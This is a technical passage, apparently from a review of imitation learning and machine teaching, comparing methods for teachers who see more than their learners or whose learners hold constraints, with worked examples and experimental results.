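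Imitation can also be worse than ignoring the teacher. In another example, the learner faces four doors. The first hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a code. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and two hide −2 each. The teacher knows which door hides the 2 and opens it. The learner would do best to work out the code by trial and error, but an imitator, not knowing where the 2 is, picks among the other three doors at random and gets −0.67 on average.

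A fact hidden from the learner does no harm if the teacher's choices don't depend on it. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) points out that trouble arises when the teacher acts very differently in states that the learner confuses. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) proposes measuring this by grouping situations that look similar to the learner and checking how often the teacher takes the same action in them. This estimates a ceiling on how often any learner with that view can agree with the teacher, which is 50% in the two-door example. A teacher could run this check before giving any demonstrations.

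The learner may also be able to work out the hidden facts from what it has seen so far. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) analyse a model in which each observation may be misleading with probability δ. If actions have predictable results, the evidence accumulates, and a learner with enough memory loses only an amount on the order of δ by copying a fully informed teacher, however long the task. If the results are random, old observations go out of date, and in the worst case the gap between the learner's behaviour and the teacher's grows with the number of steps. In simulated walking and running tasks without added randomness, a learner that copied the teacher's corrections did better than one that used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). With enough noise added to the motors, the reinforcement learner did better.

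The same gap appears when a language model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), such a teacher corrected 77% of a small model's failed attempts, while the model alone corrected 37%. But the learner can at best match the teacher's average over the solutions the teacher might have seen.

*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case in which an answer is a string of bits and is correct only if all the bits are the same. The learner starts by guessing at random. The teacher knows the last bit of the learner's attempt and recommends that bit at every position, so the teacher's own answers are always correct. The learner can't see the last bit in advance, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the recommendations average out to equal odds and the learner doesn't change at all. It would have done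 better to learn from the teacher's own answers, because the first bit of each one determines the rest.

### Training a teacher that the learner can copy

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, start from a known bound on imitation. If the teacher's and the learner's action probabilities differ by at most ε on average in the states the teacher visits, the learner's return falls short of the teacher's by at most

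2√2 · r_max · √ε / (1−γ)²,

where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Ordinary imitation reduces ε by adjusting the learner. Messikommer and colleagues also adjust the teacher, which maximizes

E[r(s,a)] − E[KL(π_T(·|s), π_L(·|s))].

The first term is the ordinary reward for the task. The second is a penalty for acting in ways the learner would not reproduce, and it influences the teacher in two ways:

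- It changes where the teacher goes. Training deducts λ₁ times the divergence from the reward at each step, so the teacher learns to avoid situations that would leave the learner guessing, even if they lie many steps ahead.
- It changes what the teacher does once it is there. A separate loss, with weight λ₂, pulls the teacher's action probabilities towards the learner's.

In the two-door task, a teacher that opens the correct door at once is certain of its action while the learner is evenly split, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. With a penalty weight of λ₁, this teacher scores 1 − 0.69λ₁ and one that looks first scores 0.9, so the teacher starts looking when λ₁ exceeds about 0.14. If looking were impossible, a penalty weight of 1 would lead the teacher to open the wrong door on purpose 27% of the time to be more predictable, and the learner would still get 0.5. Giving up some of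 the teacher's reward helps only if there is a better behaviour for the learner to copy.

The bound motivates this objective but guarantees little in practice. With γ = 0.99, it is smaller than the largest possible difference in returns only if ε is below 0.00005.

Computing the penalty requires the learner's action in every state, but the learner acts from camera images, which are slow to produce for all those states. Messikommer and colleagues therefore train a model of the learner, the proxy student, alongside the teacher. This third network predicts the learner's actions from the teacher's observations. In one task they needed images from only 128 of 4,096 parallel simulations. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) describes an earlier version of the idea for classification, in which a teacher whose features differ from the learner's learns to imitate the learner's outputs while choosing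 examples.

The first of their three tasks resembles the colour-blind learner's problem. A grid has a maze in the middle, with a safe path through lava that only the teacher can tell from the lava. An ordinary teacher takes the path, and learners that imitate it fail. The student-informed teacher walks round the maze, and its learner reached the goal in every test.

In the second task a drone has to avoid pillars. The teacher knows where they are, and the learner has a camera with a limited field of view. In the third, a robot arm opens a drawer, and the arm can block the learner's view of the handle. These are the learners' success rates:

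| Training method | Drone | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded demonstrations | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| DAgger (the teacher corrects the learner's own attempts) | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Best of the other earlier methods | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| The new system, but with a teacher that ignores the learner | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| The full system | 0.46 | 0.88 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both include a network component that the teacher and learner share, and this component apparently accounts for much of the improvement over plain imitation. Adapting the teacher added 0.08 for the drone, in only three training runs per method, and 0.27 for the drawer. The drawer gain is somewhat uncertain because the paper's text gives the full system a success rate of 0.77 instead of 0.88.

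The changes in behaviour are easier to interpret, and both are equivalent to looking before choosing a door. The drone turned its camera towards where it was flying, without any reward for doing so, and the average angle between the camera and the direction of flight fell from 63 degrees to 32. The teacher's robot arm approached the drawer in ways that left the handle visible.

### What the teacher gives up

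In the maze, the teacher earns a reward of 0.5 for each new path cell, which it gives up by walking around. In the other two tasks, the teacher gave up almost nothing. All the drone teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time and all the drawer teachers 100%, and the student-informed drawer teacher had a higher return than the ordinary one. These tasks evidently had solutions that suited both teacher and student.

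Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, tested the method on four other tasks and found a higher cost. In Corners, the reward is in one of the four corners of a grid and only the teacher knows which. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all neighbouring cells and the learner sees only the three in front of it. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task, and in QuarterCheetah the learner controls a simulated body from partly masked images.

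Their own method, RAIL, restricts the teacher more directly. It trains one network to encode the teacher's observations and another to encode the learner's, so that both observations of the same state have nearly the same encoding. This tends to remove anything that only the teacher can see. The teacher then learns the task from the encodings alone, and the learner uses the teacher's policy unchanged. The table gives the teacher's result followed by the learner's, as success rates for the first three tasks and returns for the last.

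| Task | Ordinary teacher, copied | Student-informed teacher | RAIL | Learner alone, by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 1.00 → 0.24 | 0.93 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TunnelVision | 1.00 → 0.12 | 0.95 → 0.74 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CollectHealth | 1.00 → 0.28 | 0.93 → 0.49 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.78 |
| QuarterCheetah | 2187 → −268 | 963 → 721 | 2628 → 2510 | 1824 |

The student-informed teacher gave up more than half of its return in QuarterCheetah, and its learner still did much worse than one with no teacher. Mammadov and colleagues suggest that the reward and penalty are hard to balance, although they searched for the best weight. A penalty also lets the teacher use its private information if the reward for doing so is high enough.

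RAIL removes that option. In Corners, a network that predicted the target corner from the teacher's encoding was right 25% of the time, which is chance, but it predicted the agent's position perfectly. When Mammadov and colleagues let the task reward change the encoding too, the learner's success in Corners fell to 0.28. The method requires paired observations of the same states, and nothing guarantees that the learner can reproduce the result. On the two grid tasks, the learner didn't need a teacher.

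Researchers can't retrain a human demonstrator this way, but they can hide information from one. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), people demonstrated a maze game with part of the maze out of view, and guided a robot that inserted pegs into holes whose shape they could not see. They had to explore, and the robots and game-playing agents that copied them did better on new tasks than those that copied fully informed people. How much to hide depends on the task, since demonstrators have no need to explore if they see too much and may wander almost at random if they see too little.

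Demonstrations probably work best when the teacher's view is limited to what the learner can see. In a two-dimensional version of the search for a goal, Weihs and colleagues found that imitators did nearly as well as possible when the teacher had the same field of view as the learner, and much worse when it saw even slightly further. For language models, *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) reports that a teacher with the full solution gives better guidance than one with part of it early in a long answer, but worse guidance later. A teacher that doesn't know the learner's field of view would have to infer it first.

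Song and colleagues found a way to adjust the teacher without modeling the learner's view. They trained teachers with different amounts of random noise in their motors, then had learners copy them in an environment with a fixed amount of noise. Learners did best when they copied a teacher trained with more noise than the environment had. Song and colleagues attribute this to such a teacher acting more similarly in similar states, so the learner loses less when it mistakes one state for another. The advantage disappeared when the environment had no noise.

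### Letting the learner depart from the teacher

The alternative is to leave the teacher as it is and let the learner decide when to stop copying. In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call an expert "impossibly good" if its extra information lets it get more reward than any policy available to the learner. They give criteria that an expert must meet for the learner to find its own best policy from the expert's advice alone. For experts that fail these criteria, they propose ELF Distillation, in which the learner also uses rewards from the environment. In grid worlds and a video game environment, it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

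Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, switches between imitation and reinforcement learning from state to state. An auxiliary policy tries to predict the teacher's action from what the learner sees. The imitation loss then gets the weight

w(s) = exp(−α · KL(π_T(·|s), π_aux(·|s))),

and the reinforcement learning loss gets the rest. At the two doors, the auxiliary policy can only guess, so the weight is 2^(−α), or one sixteenth if α is 4. The learner then relies mostly on trial and error until it has looked.

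On the task with the coded door, ADVISOR found the code and scored 1, while reinforcement learning alone scored 0 and imitation alone scored −0.59. The difference was smaller on more realistic tasks. In simulated homes, ADVISOR reached a given location 88% of the time, against 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. It found an object of a given type 30% of the time, slightly less often than reinforcement learning at 32%.

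Both methods need rewards from the environment during training. A learner that must infer the reward from demonstrations doesn't receive them, so it cannot discover by trial and error that looking is useful. The choice of demonstrations therefore matters more for reward learners than for the imitators in these experiments.

### What carries over to learners that infer rewards

The nearest experimental evidence comes from GAIL, which matches the teacher's overall distribution of states and actions, much as a feature-matching learner matches feature totals. Weihs and colleagues included it in a group of demonstration-based methods that scored −0.09 on the task with the coded door, so matching totals apparently does not make up for the learner seeing less than the teacher.

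The two-door example shows why the result depends on the learner's features. Suppose the learner has one feature for finding the reward and another for looking, with true weights of 1 and −0.1. The direct teacher's feature totals are (1, 0), which the learner cannot reach. It gets closest, at (0.6, 0.2), by looking one time in five, for a return of 0.58. The teacher that looks first has totals of (1, 1), which the learner can match exactly for a return of 0.9, the same as an imitator would get.

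Now suppose the learner's features record only which door it opens and whether it looks. From the same careful demonstration, it learns that it should look once and open each door half the time. The most random policy that fits is to look, ignore the result and pick a door at random. This returns 0.4, which is less than it would have got by learning from the direct teacher. A learner that copies actions doesn't make this mistake, because it learns which action follows which observation, and the feature totals don't record that.

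A learner that infers a reward and then plans for itself has a further advantage, but only if it understands what the teacher can see. If it knows that the teacher could see the reward, it can learn from the direct demonstrations which outcome is valuable. If it also knows the penalty for looking, it can decide to look and get 0.9 without any sacrifice by the teacher. A learner that assumes the teacher sees no more than it does will conclude that the penalty is at least 0.5, since otherwise the teacher would have looked, and it will guess.

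The careful demonstration has the opposite problem. A learner that assumes the teacher is as uninformed as itself draws the right conclusion from the look, but one that knows the teacher could already see the reward may conclude that the teacher enjoys looking. To choose between the two demonstrations, a teacher has to know both what the learner can see and what it believes the teacher can see.

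## Choosing demonstrations when the learner's constraints are known

Some learners see everything the teacher sees but still won't copy what the teacher does. A vegetarian may refuse to roast a chicken, and a trainee surgeon may consider an expert's technique too risky to attempt. Tschiatschek and colleagues model such learners as weighing imitation against their own preferences, so a teacher who knows these preferences can predict the result of any demonstration.

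### A learner with preferences of its own

The model has two sets of features. The true reward depends on the reward features, whose discounted totals under a policy π are μ_r(π). The learner's preferences depend on the preference features, with totals μ_c(π), which record such things as time spent near a hazard. After seeing demonstrations with average reward-feature totals μ̂, the learner chooses the policy that maximizes

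H(π) − C_r‖ξ_r‖ − C_c‖ξ_c‖

subject to

|μ_r(π)[i] − μ̂[i]| ≤ δ_r[i] + ξ_r[i] for every reward feature i, and

g_j(μ_c(π)) ≤ δ_c[j] + ξ_c[j] for every preference constraint j.

H(π) is the causal entropy, so the learner still takes the most random policy when nothing else decides the matter. Each g_j is a convex function, and in the simplest case it is just the total of one preference feature. The other symbols describe how far the learner may depart from the demonstrations and from its own limits:

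- The hard slack δ is a fixed allowance. Departures up to this size cost the learner nothing.
- The soft slack ξ is whatever the learner takes beyond the allowance. It pays C_r per unit for failing to match the teacher and C_c per unit for breaking its own limits.

For example, someone who happily eats meat once a week has a hard slack of one meal. If more meat meals would bother them only a little, C_c is small. A strict vegetarian has no hard slack and a very large C_c.

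Suppose that both weights are so large that entropy no longer matters, and that C_c is much larger than C_r. The learner then never breaks its limits, and the totals it can reach within them form its feasible set. It matches the demonstrated totals exactly if they lie in this set, and otherwise settles on the nearest point in the set, called the projection. The feasible set is convex because a mixture of two acceptable policies is also acceptable, so with Euclidean distance there is only one nearest point.

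### The nearest acceptable policy can be a bad one

In the paper's example, an agent on a grid collects stars, worth 1 each, and pluses, worth 0.9 each, and the learner dislikes coloured cells near some of the objects. A version without the grid is easier to calculate. Suppose an agent can collect any non-negative numbers of stars and pluses that add up to at most 10, and the learner accepts at most one star.

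| The teacher shows (stars, pluses) | Value | The learner collects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (5, 5) | 9.5 | (1, 5) | 5.5 |
| (2, 8) | 9.2 | (1, 8) | 8.2 |
| (1, 9) | 9.1 | (1, 9) | 9.1 |
| (0, 10) | 9 | (0, 10) | 9 |

The optimal demonstration produces the worst learner in the table. The learner collects nine fewer stars than the teacher and no pluses in their place, because the teacher collected no pluses and each one would take the learner further from the demonstrated totals. The learner has no information that a plus is worth almost as much as a star. Each time the teacher replaces a star with a plus, the demonstration loses 0.1 in value and the learner gains 0.9, until the demonstration contains only the one star that the learner accepts.

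Theorem 1 of Tschiatschek and colleagues defines the value of learner-aware teaching as the difference between the best feasible point and the nearest one. If F is the feasible set and Proj_F the projection onto it, this value is

max { w*·μ : μ in F } − w*·Proj_F(μ_r(π*)) ≥ 0.

In the example, the difference is 9.1 − 1 = 8.1. It cannot be negative, because the projection is in F and so cannot be better than the best point in F. For simplicity, the theorem assumes that the teacher can convey exact feature totals instead of a finite number of demonstrations.

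A teacher with less information should obviously do worse, and one of the conference reviewers of Tschiatschek and colleagues remarked that this made the results sound trivial. But how much worse depends on the shape of the feasible set. Suppose the learner accepts up to five objects of any kind instead of one star. Shown (10, 0), it collects (5, 0), which is the best it can do, so the aware teacher gains nothing. A learner that tires after five objects should follow the demonstration and stop early, whereas one that avoids stars should do something the optimal demonstration never includes.

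A learner that can almost copy the teacher can't lose much reward either way. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as in the 2ε guarantee, the gap is at most ‖w*‖ times the distance from the optimal totals to the feasible set. In the star example, this bound is 1.35 × 9, or about 12, which is correct but loose.

### Finding the best demonstration for strict limits

A teacher facing a learner with strict limits can find the best policy within those limits and demonstrate it. This works because the learner ends up somewhere in its feasible set whatever the teacher shows, and it copies exactly any policy whose totals lie in that set. The teacher therefore doesn't have to search through possible demonstrations and simulate the learner's response to each. Tschiatschek and colleagues call this teacher AWARE-CMDP, after the constrained Markov decision process it solves.

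If the constraints are linear, the problem is a linear program. Its unknowns are the numbers z(s,a), the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The teacher maximizes the total reward

Σ z(s,a) w*·φ_r(s)

subject to three conditions:

- Σₐ z(s′,a) = P₀(s′) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) z(s,a) for every state s′. The visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there, P₀, plus the discounted arrivals from other states, where T gives the dynamics.
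- Σ z(s,a) φ_c(s)[j] ≤ δ_c[j] for every preference feature j, which keeps the policy within the learner's limits.
- No z(s,a) is negative.

The policy then takes action a in state s with probability z(s,a) / Σ_b z(s,b). A grid of 10 × 10 cells with five actions has only 500 unknowns, and a standard solver finds the exact optimum.

The solution may be a random policy even when the environment is deterministic. On the six-cell grid, the detour enters the bottom-left cell after three moves, which counts as 0.73 discounted visits. Suppose the learner no longer refuses to enter this cell but accepts at most half that many visits. The detour then exceeds the limit, and the direct route across the grey cell returns −0.92. The best acceptable policy chooses each route with equal probability and returns −0.80. The teacher has to show both routes equally often, so one demonstration is no longer enough.

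### A learner that bends its own rules

Because many preferences are not absolute, the soft version of the model lets the learner exceed its limits, with a penalty of C_c for each unit over. The learner's preference for random policies then matters again.

A single choice is enough to illustrate how this learner behaves. It can take a star, take a plus or do nothing, and it dislikes a hazard beside the star. Let C_r be 5 and C_c be 10, with no hard slack, and let p and q be the probabilities of taking the star and the plus. If the teacher always takes the star, the learner maximizes

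H − 5(1 − p) − 5q − 10p.

If the teacher always takes the star, the learner scores the star at −5, because taking it adds 5 for bringing the learner closer to the teacher but the hazard subtracts 10. The plus also scores −5, because the teacher never took one, and doing nothing scores 0. The learner chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so it does nothing 98.7% of the time and collects an average reward of 0.013. If the teacher always takes the plus instead, the star scores −15 and the plus scores 5. The learner then takes the plus 99.3% of the time and collects an average reward of 0.89.

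The same holds over many steps. The learner acts as if it had inferred a reward with a weight between −C_r and C_r on each reward feature and a penalty between 0 and C_c on each preference feature. C_r therefore limits how strongly any demonstration can push the learner toward or away from a reward feature, and C_c limits how strongly the learner avoids violating a preference.

For this learner, the teacher's problem has one optimization inside another. It wants the policy π_T that gives the learner's policy π_L the highest return, but π_L is itself the solution to the learner's problem, which depends on π_T. This is a bilevel problem. The teacher could solve the inner problem afresh for every candidate demonstration, but that would take a long time. AWARE-BIL, the method of Tschiatschek and colleagues, replaces the inner problem with its optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions),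 a list of equations and inequalities that a solution must satisfy. The teacher can then search directly over the weights that the learner might end up with. The reward weights must lie between −C_r and C_r, and there are two possibilities for the preferences:

- The learner stays within its hard slack, and the penalties lie anywhere between 0 and C_c.
- The learner exceeds its hard slack, and the penalties equal C_c, because that is exactly what a further unit costs it.

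AWARE-BIL solves the problem once for each possibility and keeps the better solution. The teacher then demonstrates the policy for that solution's weights, and the learner reproduces it.

The main experiments use a hard slack of zero. The learner's policy has some chance of entering any given cell, so it always exceeds this limit slightly and the penalties must equal C_c. In principle, the teacher then has only three numbers to choose, one weight for each kind of object in the experiment.

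Even so, the best weights are hard to find because the problem is not convex. A small change in a weight can send the learner to a different object, so the return may have several peaks as the weights vary. AWARE-BIL uses a variant of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It estimates the slope by changing each weight slightly, solves a linear problem to find a promising direction, searches along that direction for the best point and repeats. Because this may stop at a lower peak, Tschiatschek and colleagues run it from two starting points, one with all weights at zero and one with the reward weights that the learner would infer from the agnostic teacher, and keep the better result. Unlike AWARE-CMDP, AWARE-BIL does not guarantee the best demonstration.

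### What the experiments found

The experiments use object worlds, which are grids with two stars worth 1 each, two pluses worth 0.9 each and two dots worth 0.2 each. An object reappears as soon as the agent collects it, so the best policy is to go to a star and stay there. Each collection ends the task with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.99.

The grids also contain distractors, which do not affect the true reward but which some learners want to avoid. One green distractor is in the same cell as a star and another is one cell away from the other star. Yellow distractors are one cell away from one plus and two cells away from the other. The five learners dislike progressively more:

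- L1 has no preferences.
- L2 dislikes being in the same cell as a green distractor or one cell away from it.
- L3 also dislikes being two cells away from a green distractor or in the same cell as a yellow one.
- L4 also dislikes being one cell away from a yellow distractor.
- L5 also dislikes being two cells away from a yellow distractor.

The preferences of L2 and L3 therefore conflict with both stars. L4's preferences conflict with both stars and one plus. L5's preferences conflict with both stars and both pluses, which leaves L5 only the dots.

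Tschiatschek and colleagues taught each learner on ten random 10 × 10 worlds, using six combinations of weights. The table gives the learner's average reward after learning from the agnostic teacher, followed by its reward after learning from AWARE-BIL.

| C_r | C_c | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7.99 / 8.00 | 0.01 / 7.20 | 0.01 / 4.86 | 0.01 / 3.15 | 0.00 / 1.30 |
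| 10 | 10 | 8.34 / 8.33 | 0.17 / 6.90 | 0.01 / 5.03 | 0.01 / 3.27 | 0.00 / 1.35 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.99 / 8.00 | 0.17 / 6.64 | 0.01 / 4.87 | 0.01 / 3.16 | 0.00 / 1.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.67 / 5.93 | 0.15 / 4.49 | 0.16 / 3.56 | 0.11 / 2.30 | 0.08 / 0.93 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.36 / 8.34 | 8.14 / 8.13 | 0.01 / 5.20 | 0.01 / 3.43 | 0.00 / 1.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 8.36 / 8.33 | 8.39 / 8.36 | 8.46 / 8.44 | 8.46 / 8.44 | 8.49 / 8.46 |

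The paper's main result is in the first row, where L2 gets almost nothing from the agnostic teacher and 7.20 from the aware one. The cause is the same as in the single choice between a star and a plus. Demonstrations that go only to a star cannot overcome the learner's dislike of the distractors and give it no reason to go to a plus.

Awareness doesn't help in the last row, where the learner puts ten times as much weight on matching the teacher as on its own preferences and goes to the stars anyway. The agnostic teacher does slightly better, by 0.02 or 0.03. An aware teacher could always give the same demonstration, so the gap presumably comes from the approximate search.

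The fifth row shows how abruptly the agnostic teacher can fail. L2 does equally well with both teachers, but L3 gets 0.01 from the agnostic teacher and 5.20 from the other. Perhaps more than one of L3's dislikes applies at each star, so that the combined penalties cancel the most that a star can be worth to it. L2 drops from 8.14 to 0.17 when C_c rises from 5 to 10. A teacher therefore has to know how strong the learner's preferences are, as well as what they are, to tell whether it can safely demonstrate the optimal policy. A teacher that can run AWARE-BIL has little reason not to, since the largest loss in the table is 0.03 and the largest gain is 7.19.

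L1 has no preferences, yet it gains 0.26 from the aware teacher when C_r is 1. This weight on matching is so low that L1 behaves quite randomly even after perfect demonstrations. The aware teacher probably helps by leading L1 to collect the pluses it comes across, which the agnostic teacher's demonstrations would lead it to avoid.

One reviewer asked why the aware teacher's results get worse as the learner has more preferences, and whether the method would fail if it had many. The results get worse partly because fewer objects remain. An agent that starts on an object and stays there makes 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.2, discounted collections on average. This is worth 9.2 at a star, 8.3 at a plus and 1.8 at a dot, so 1.30 is a reasonably good score for L5. The results for L3 and L4 are harder to explain, since both have at least one plus left but score far below 8.3. Their results also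 vary more between worlds, with standard errors of about 0.3 compared with 0.01 for L2. In some worlds, the areas they avoid may cover the pluses or the way to them, or the search may have stopped at a local optimum.

The results for strict limits suggest that the number of preferences is not a problem in itself. In these tests, the learners accepted at most 2.5 discounted steps for each preference feature.

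| Learner | Grid | Agnostic teacher | AWARE-CMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 × 10 | 8.42 | 8.42 |
| L2 | 10 × 10 | 3.94 | 7.62 |
| L3 | 10 × 10 | 3.11 | 7.68 |
| L1 | 20 × 20 | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| L2 | 20 × 20 | 3.95 | 7.19 |
| L3 | 20 × 20 | 3.26 | 7.39 |

L3 now does as well as L2 with the aware teacher, although it has twice as many preferences. L1 does exactly as well with the agnostic teacher as with the aware one, as Theorem 1 implies for a learner that accepts the optimal policy. The agnostic teacher does better with L2 and L3 than it did in most of the soft tests, presumably because these learners can use their allowance at the stars.

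The simulated learners follow exactly the model that the aware teacher assumes, and the teacher knows all their weights and limits. The experiments therefore measure the value of perfect knowledge about the learner, which no teacher of people will have. The conference's reviewers considered the empirical results weak because the grids were small and the rewards linear, but they thought the novelty of the problem outweighed this. Tschiatschek and colleagues left tests with people for future work.

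### Working around a constraint or changing it

The model takes the learner's constraints as fixed, but a real teacher can sometimes change them. A cookery teacher could try to persuade the vegetarian, and a surgical trainer could build up a novice's confidence. In the star example, the agnostic teacher's learner ends up 9 below the optimum. Better demonstrations recover 8.1 of this, and the remaining 0.9 is due to the constraint itself, so no demonstration can recover it. Accepting one more star would improve the learner's result by only 0.1. For strict linear limits, solving the linear program also shows how much slightly relaxing each limit would improve the result, so the teacher can see which limits are worth discussing.

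Better demonstrations recover less of the loss when a learner has few options left. In the first row of the experiment, taking L1's 8.00 as the best possible result, they recover 90% of what L2 loses with the agnostic teacher, but only 16% of what L5 loses. If L5's preferences are mistaken, changing them would be worth about five times as much as adapting the demonstrations to them.

The model cannot be used to determine whether the learner's preferences are mistaken. In another of the paper's examples, a car's autopilot prefers motorways because they are safer, while the teacher demonstrates the most fuel-efficient route. One reviewer objected that the teacher, not the learner, appears to be at fault here, since it encourages the learner to break rules and endanger people. The objection also applies to the mathematics, because the teacher maximizes only the true reward and treats the learner's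 preferences only as an obstacle.

With strict limits this does little harm, because the learner never does anything it would not accept. But when the limits are not strict, AWARE-BIL may choose a demonstration because it leads the learner to break its own rules. When C_r is 10 and C_c is 5, L2 scores 8.13 with the aware teacher, about the same as after watching the agnostic teacher go to a star. L2 probably also goes to the stars, despite the distractors it would rather avoid. This is harmless if the distractor is meaningless, but for the autopilot it would mean that the teacher has found the most effective way to get the car to break a safety rule.

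A reasonable policy would depend on where the constraint comes from. A teacher has to work around a physical limit, but may be able to supply a missing feature. If the constraint protects something that the teacher's reward omits, such as safety, the teacher's reward needs to change. The model represents all of these as preferences, so the teacher must tell them apart by other means.

Working around a constraint can also leave the learner with less reward if the constraint is temporary. Suppose the learner in the star example stops minding stars after the lesson. If it learned from (1, 9), it still collects 9.1, but if it learned from (10, 0), it now collects 10. Even so, the agnostic demonstration is better only if the constraint is more than 90% likely to disappear before the learner acts. A trainer who expects a novice surgeon to become more confident could demonstrate the cautious technique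 now and the expert one later.

A learner that understood why the teacher took only one star would not need a second lesson. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* is the study of learners that infer the demonstrator's constraints as well as its reward. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. The demonstration (1, 9) is optimal if stars and pluses are worth the same. It is also optimal if stars are worth more but the teacher may take only one. The teacher would have to tell the learner which is true.

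### When the teacher cannot adapt

Other researchers address the mismatch by adapting the learner, which is the only option when the demonstrations already exist. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) treats imitation as an optimization problem with added safety constraints. The expert may break these constraints, or may behave safely but have a body different from the learner's, as when a robot learns to walk from recordings of people.

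*Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) describes a learner that estimates whether it can reproduce each demonstration and gives less weight to those it probably cannot. Its policies outperformed those of other imitation methods in several environments.

In the star example, if half the demonstrations are (10, 0) and half are (1, 9), their average is (5.5, 4.5). A learner that accepts one star then collects (1, 4.5), worth 5.05. If it filtered out the demonstrations it can't follow, it would get 9.1. But if every demonstration is (10, 0), filtering leaves it nothing to learn from. Filtering also doesn't help the learner use demonstrations that are nearly feasible, or feasible but not optimal for it. For example, (2, 8) is nearly feasible and contains almost everything the learner needs to know.

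## Discovering the learner's constraints while teaching

A teacher rarely knows a learner's limits in advance, and a guess that suits one learner may fail another. In the earlier star-and-plus example, stars are worth 1, pluses are worth 0.9, and a learner can collect at most ten objects. The table shows the learner's return if it has no further limit, accepts at most one star, or accepts at most one plus.

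| The teacher shows (stars, pluses) | No limit | At most one star | At most one plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 9.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| (1, 9) | 9.1 | 9.1 | 1.9 |

Tschiatschek and colleagues state that without feedback a teacher can generally do no better than an agnostic teacher. They don't prove this, and whether it holds depends on how much the teacher knows about the learner. A teacher who knew the learner was one of these three could show (5, 5) and be sure of at least 5.5, while the optimal demonstration might produce only 1. But if the learner might also refuse both kinds of object, the worst case is 0 whatever the teacher shows.

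The learner's response to a demonstration is much more useful than a guess. If the teacher shows ten stars and the learner collects one, something is stopping it. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore let the two interact in rounds:

1. The teacher gives a demonstration, usually starting with the optimal policy.
2. The learner finds the acceptable policy whose feature totals are closest to the demonstrated ones.
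3. The teacher observes the totals of that policy and chooses the next demonstration.

The learner has strict limits and measures closeness by Euclidean distance. Both parties observe each other's totals exactly. The teacher knows all this, and the only thing it doesn't know is the feasible set F. μ_T denotes the totals of the demonstration, and μ_L denotes those of the response.

### Ruling out what the learner would have done

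The first algorithm, ADAWARE-VOL, keeps an estimate of the feasible set. The estimate starts as everything that is possible in the environment. After each response, the teacher keeps only the points μ in the estimate for which

(μ_T − μ_L)·(μ − μ_L) ≤ 0.

This removes everything on the demonstration's side of a flat boundary that passes through the response, perpendicular to the line between the response and the demonstration. No acceptable policy can lie on that side. If one did, the learner could have come closer to the demonstration by mixing a little of that policy into its response. The mixture would also have been acceptable because F is convex.

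The teacher then demonstrates the best remaining policy, which it finds by solving a linear program. Each round adds one inequality to the program. The teacher stops when the learner's response is within ε of the demonstration.

In the star example, the learner responds to (10, 0) with (1, 0). The difference is (9, 0), so the inequality becomes "at most one star", which is the learner's limit. The best remaining policy is (1, 9). The learner copies it, so the teacher finishes after two demonstrations.

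A learner that accepts at most one plus would have copied (10, 0), and the teacher would have stopped without discovering the limit. This is efficient because the algorithm discovers only limits that prevent the learner from copying a better policy.

Tschiatschek and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that when the algorithm stops, the learner's return is within ε of the best return of any policy it could accept. The cuts never remove an acceptable policy from the estimate, so the teacher's demonstration is at least as good as the best acceptable policy. At the end, the learner's totals are within ε of the demonstration's, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the learner's return is at most ε lower.

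If F has flat sides described by m inequalities, the theorem also limits the number of rounds to the order of m^d, where d is the number of reward features. The proof relies on each round eliminating one face of F, counting edges and corners as faces, so the number of faces limits the number of rounds. This step has a small gap, because two demonstrations can lead the learner to the same sharp corner from different directions. The order of growth still holds, because each new cut at a corner must be at 90 degrees or more to the earlier ones, which means this can happen only a few times per corner.

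The limit grows quickly with the number of reward features, and m counts all the sides of F, including those that come from the environment. The star learner has only one preference, but the environment adds three sides to F, for a total of four, so the theorem allows about 16 rounds when two are enough. If F has curved sides, the algorithm still stops eventually. Each cut removes every point within ε of the last demonstration, and only finitely many points that far apart fit into a bounded set.

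In their experiments, Tschiatschek and colleagues placed each boundary a tenth of the way from the learner's response to the demonstration, so that small errors in the response would be less likely to cut off acceptable policies. This slows the teacher. In the star example, the teacher now learns from the first response only that the learner accepts at most 1.9 stars, and needs a few more rounds to get close to 9.1.

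### Aiming just ahead of the learner

The second algorithm, ADAWARE-LIN, does not estimate the feasible set at all. The teacher takes the learner's present totals and aims a step beyond them in the direction of the true reward,

μ_T = μ_L + αw*,

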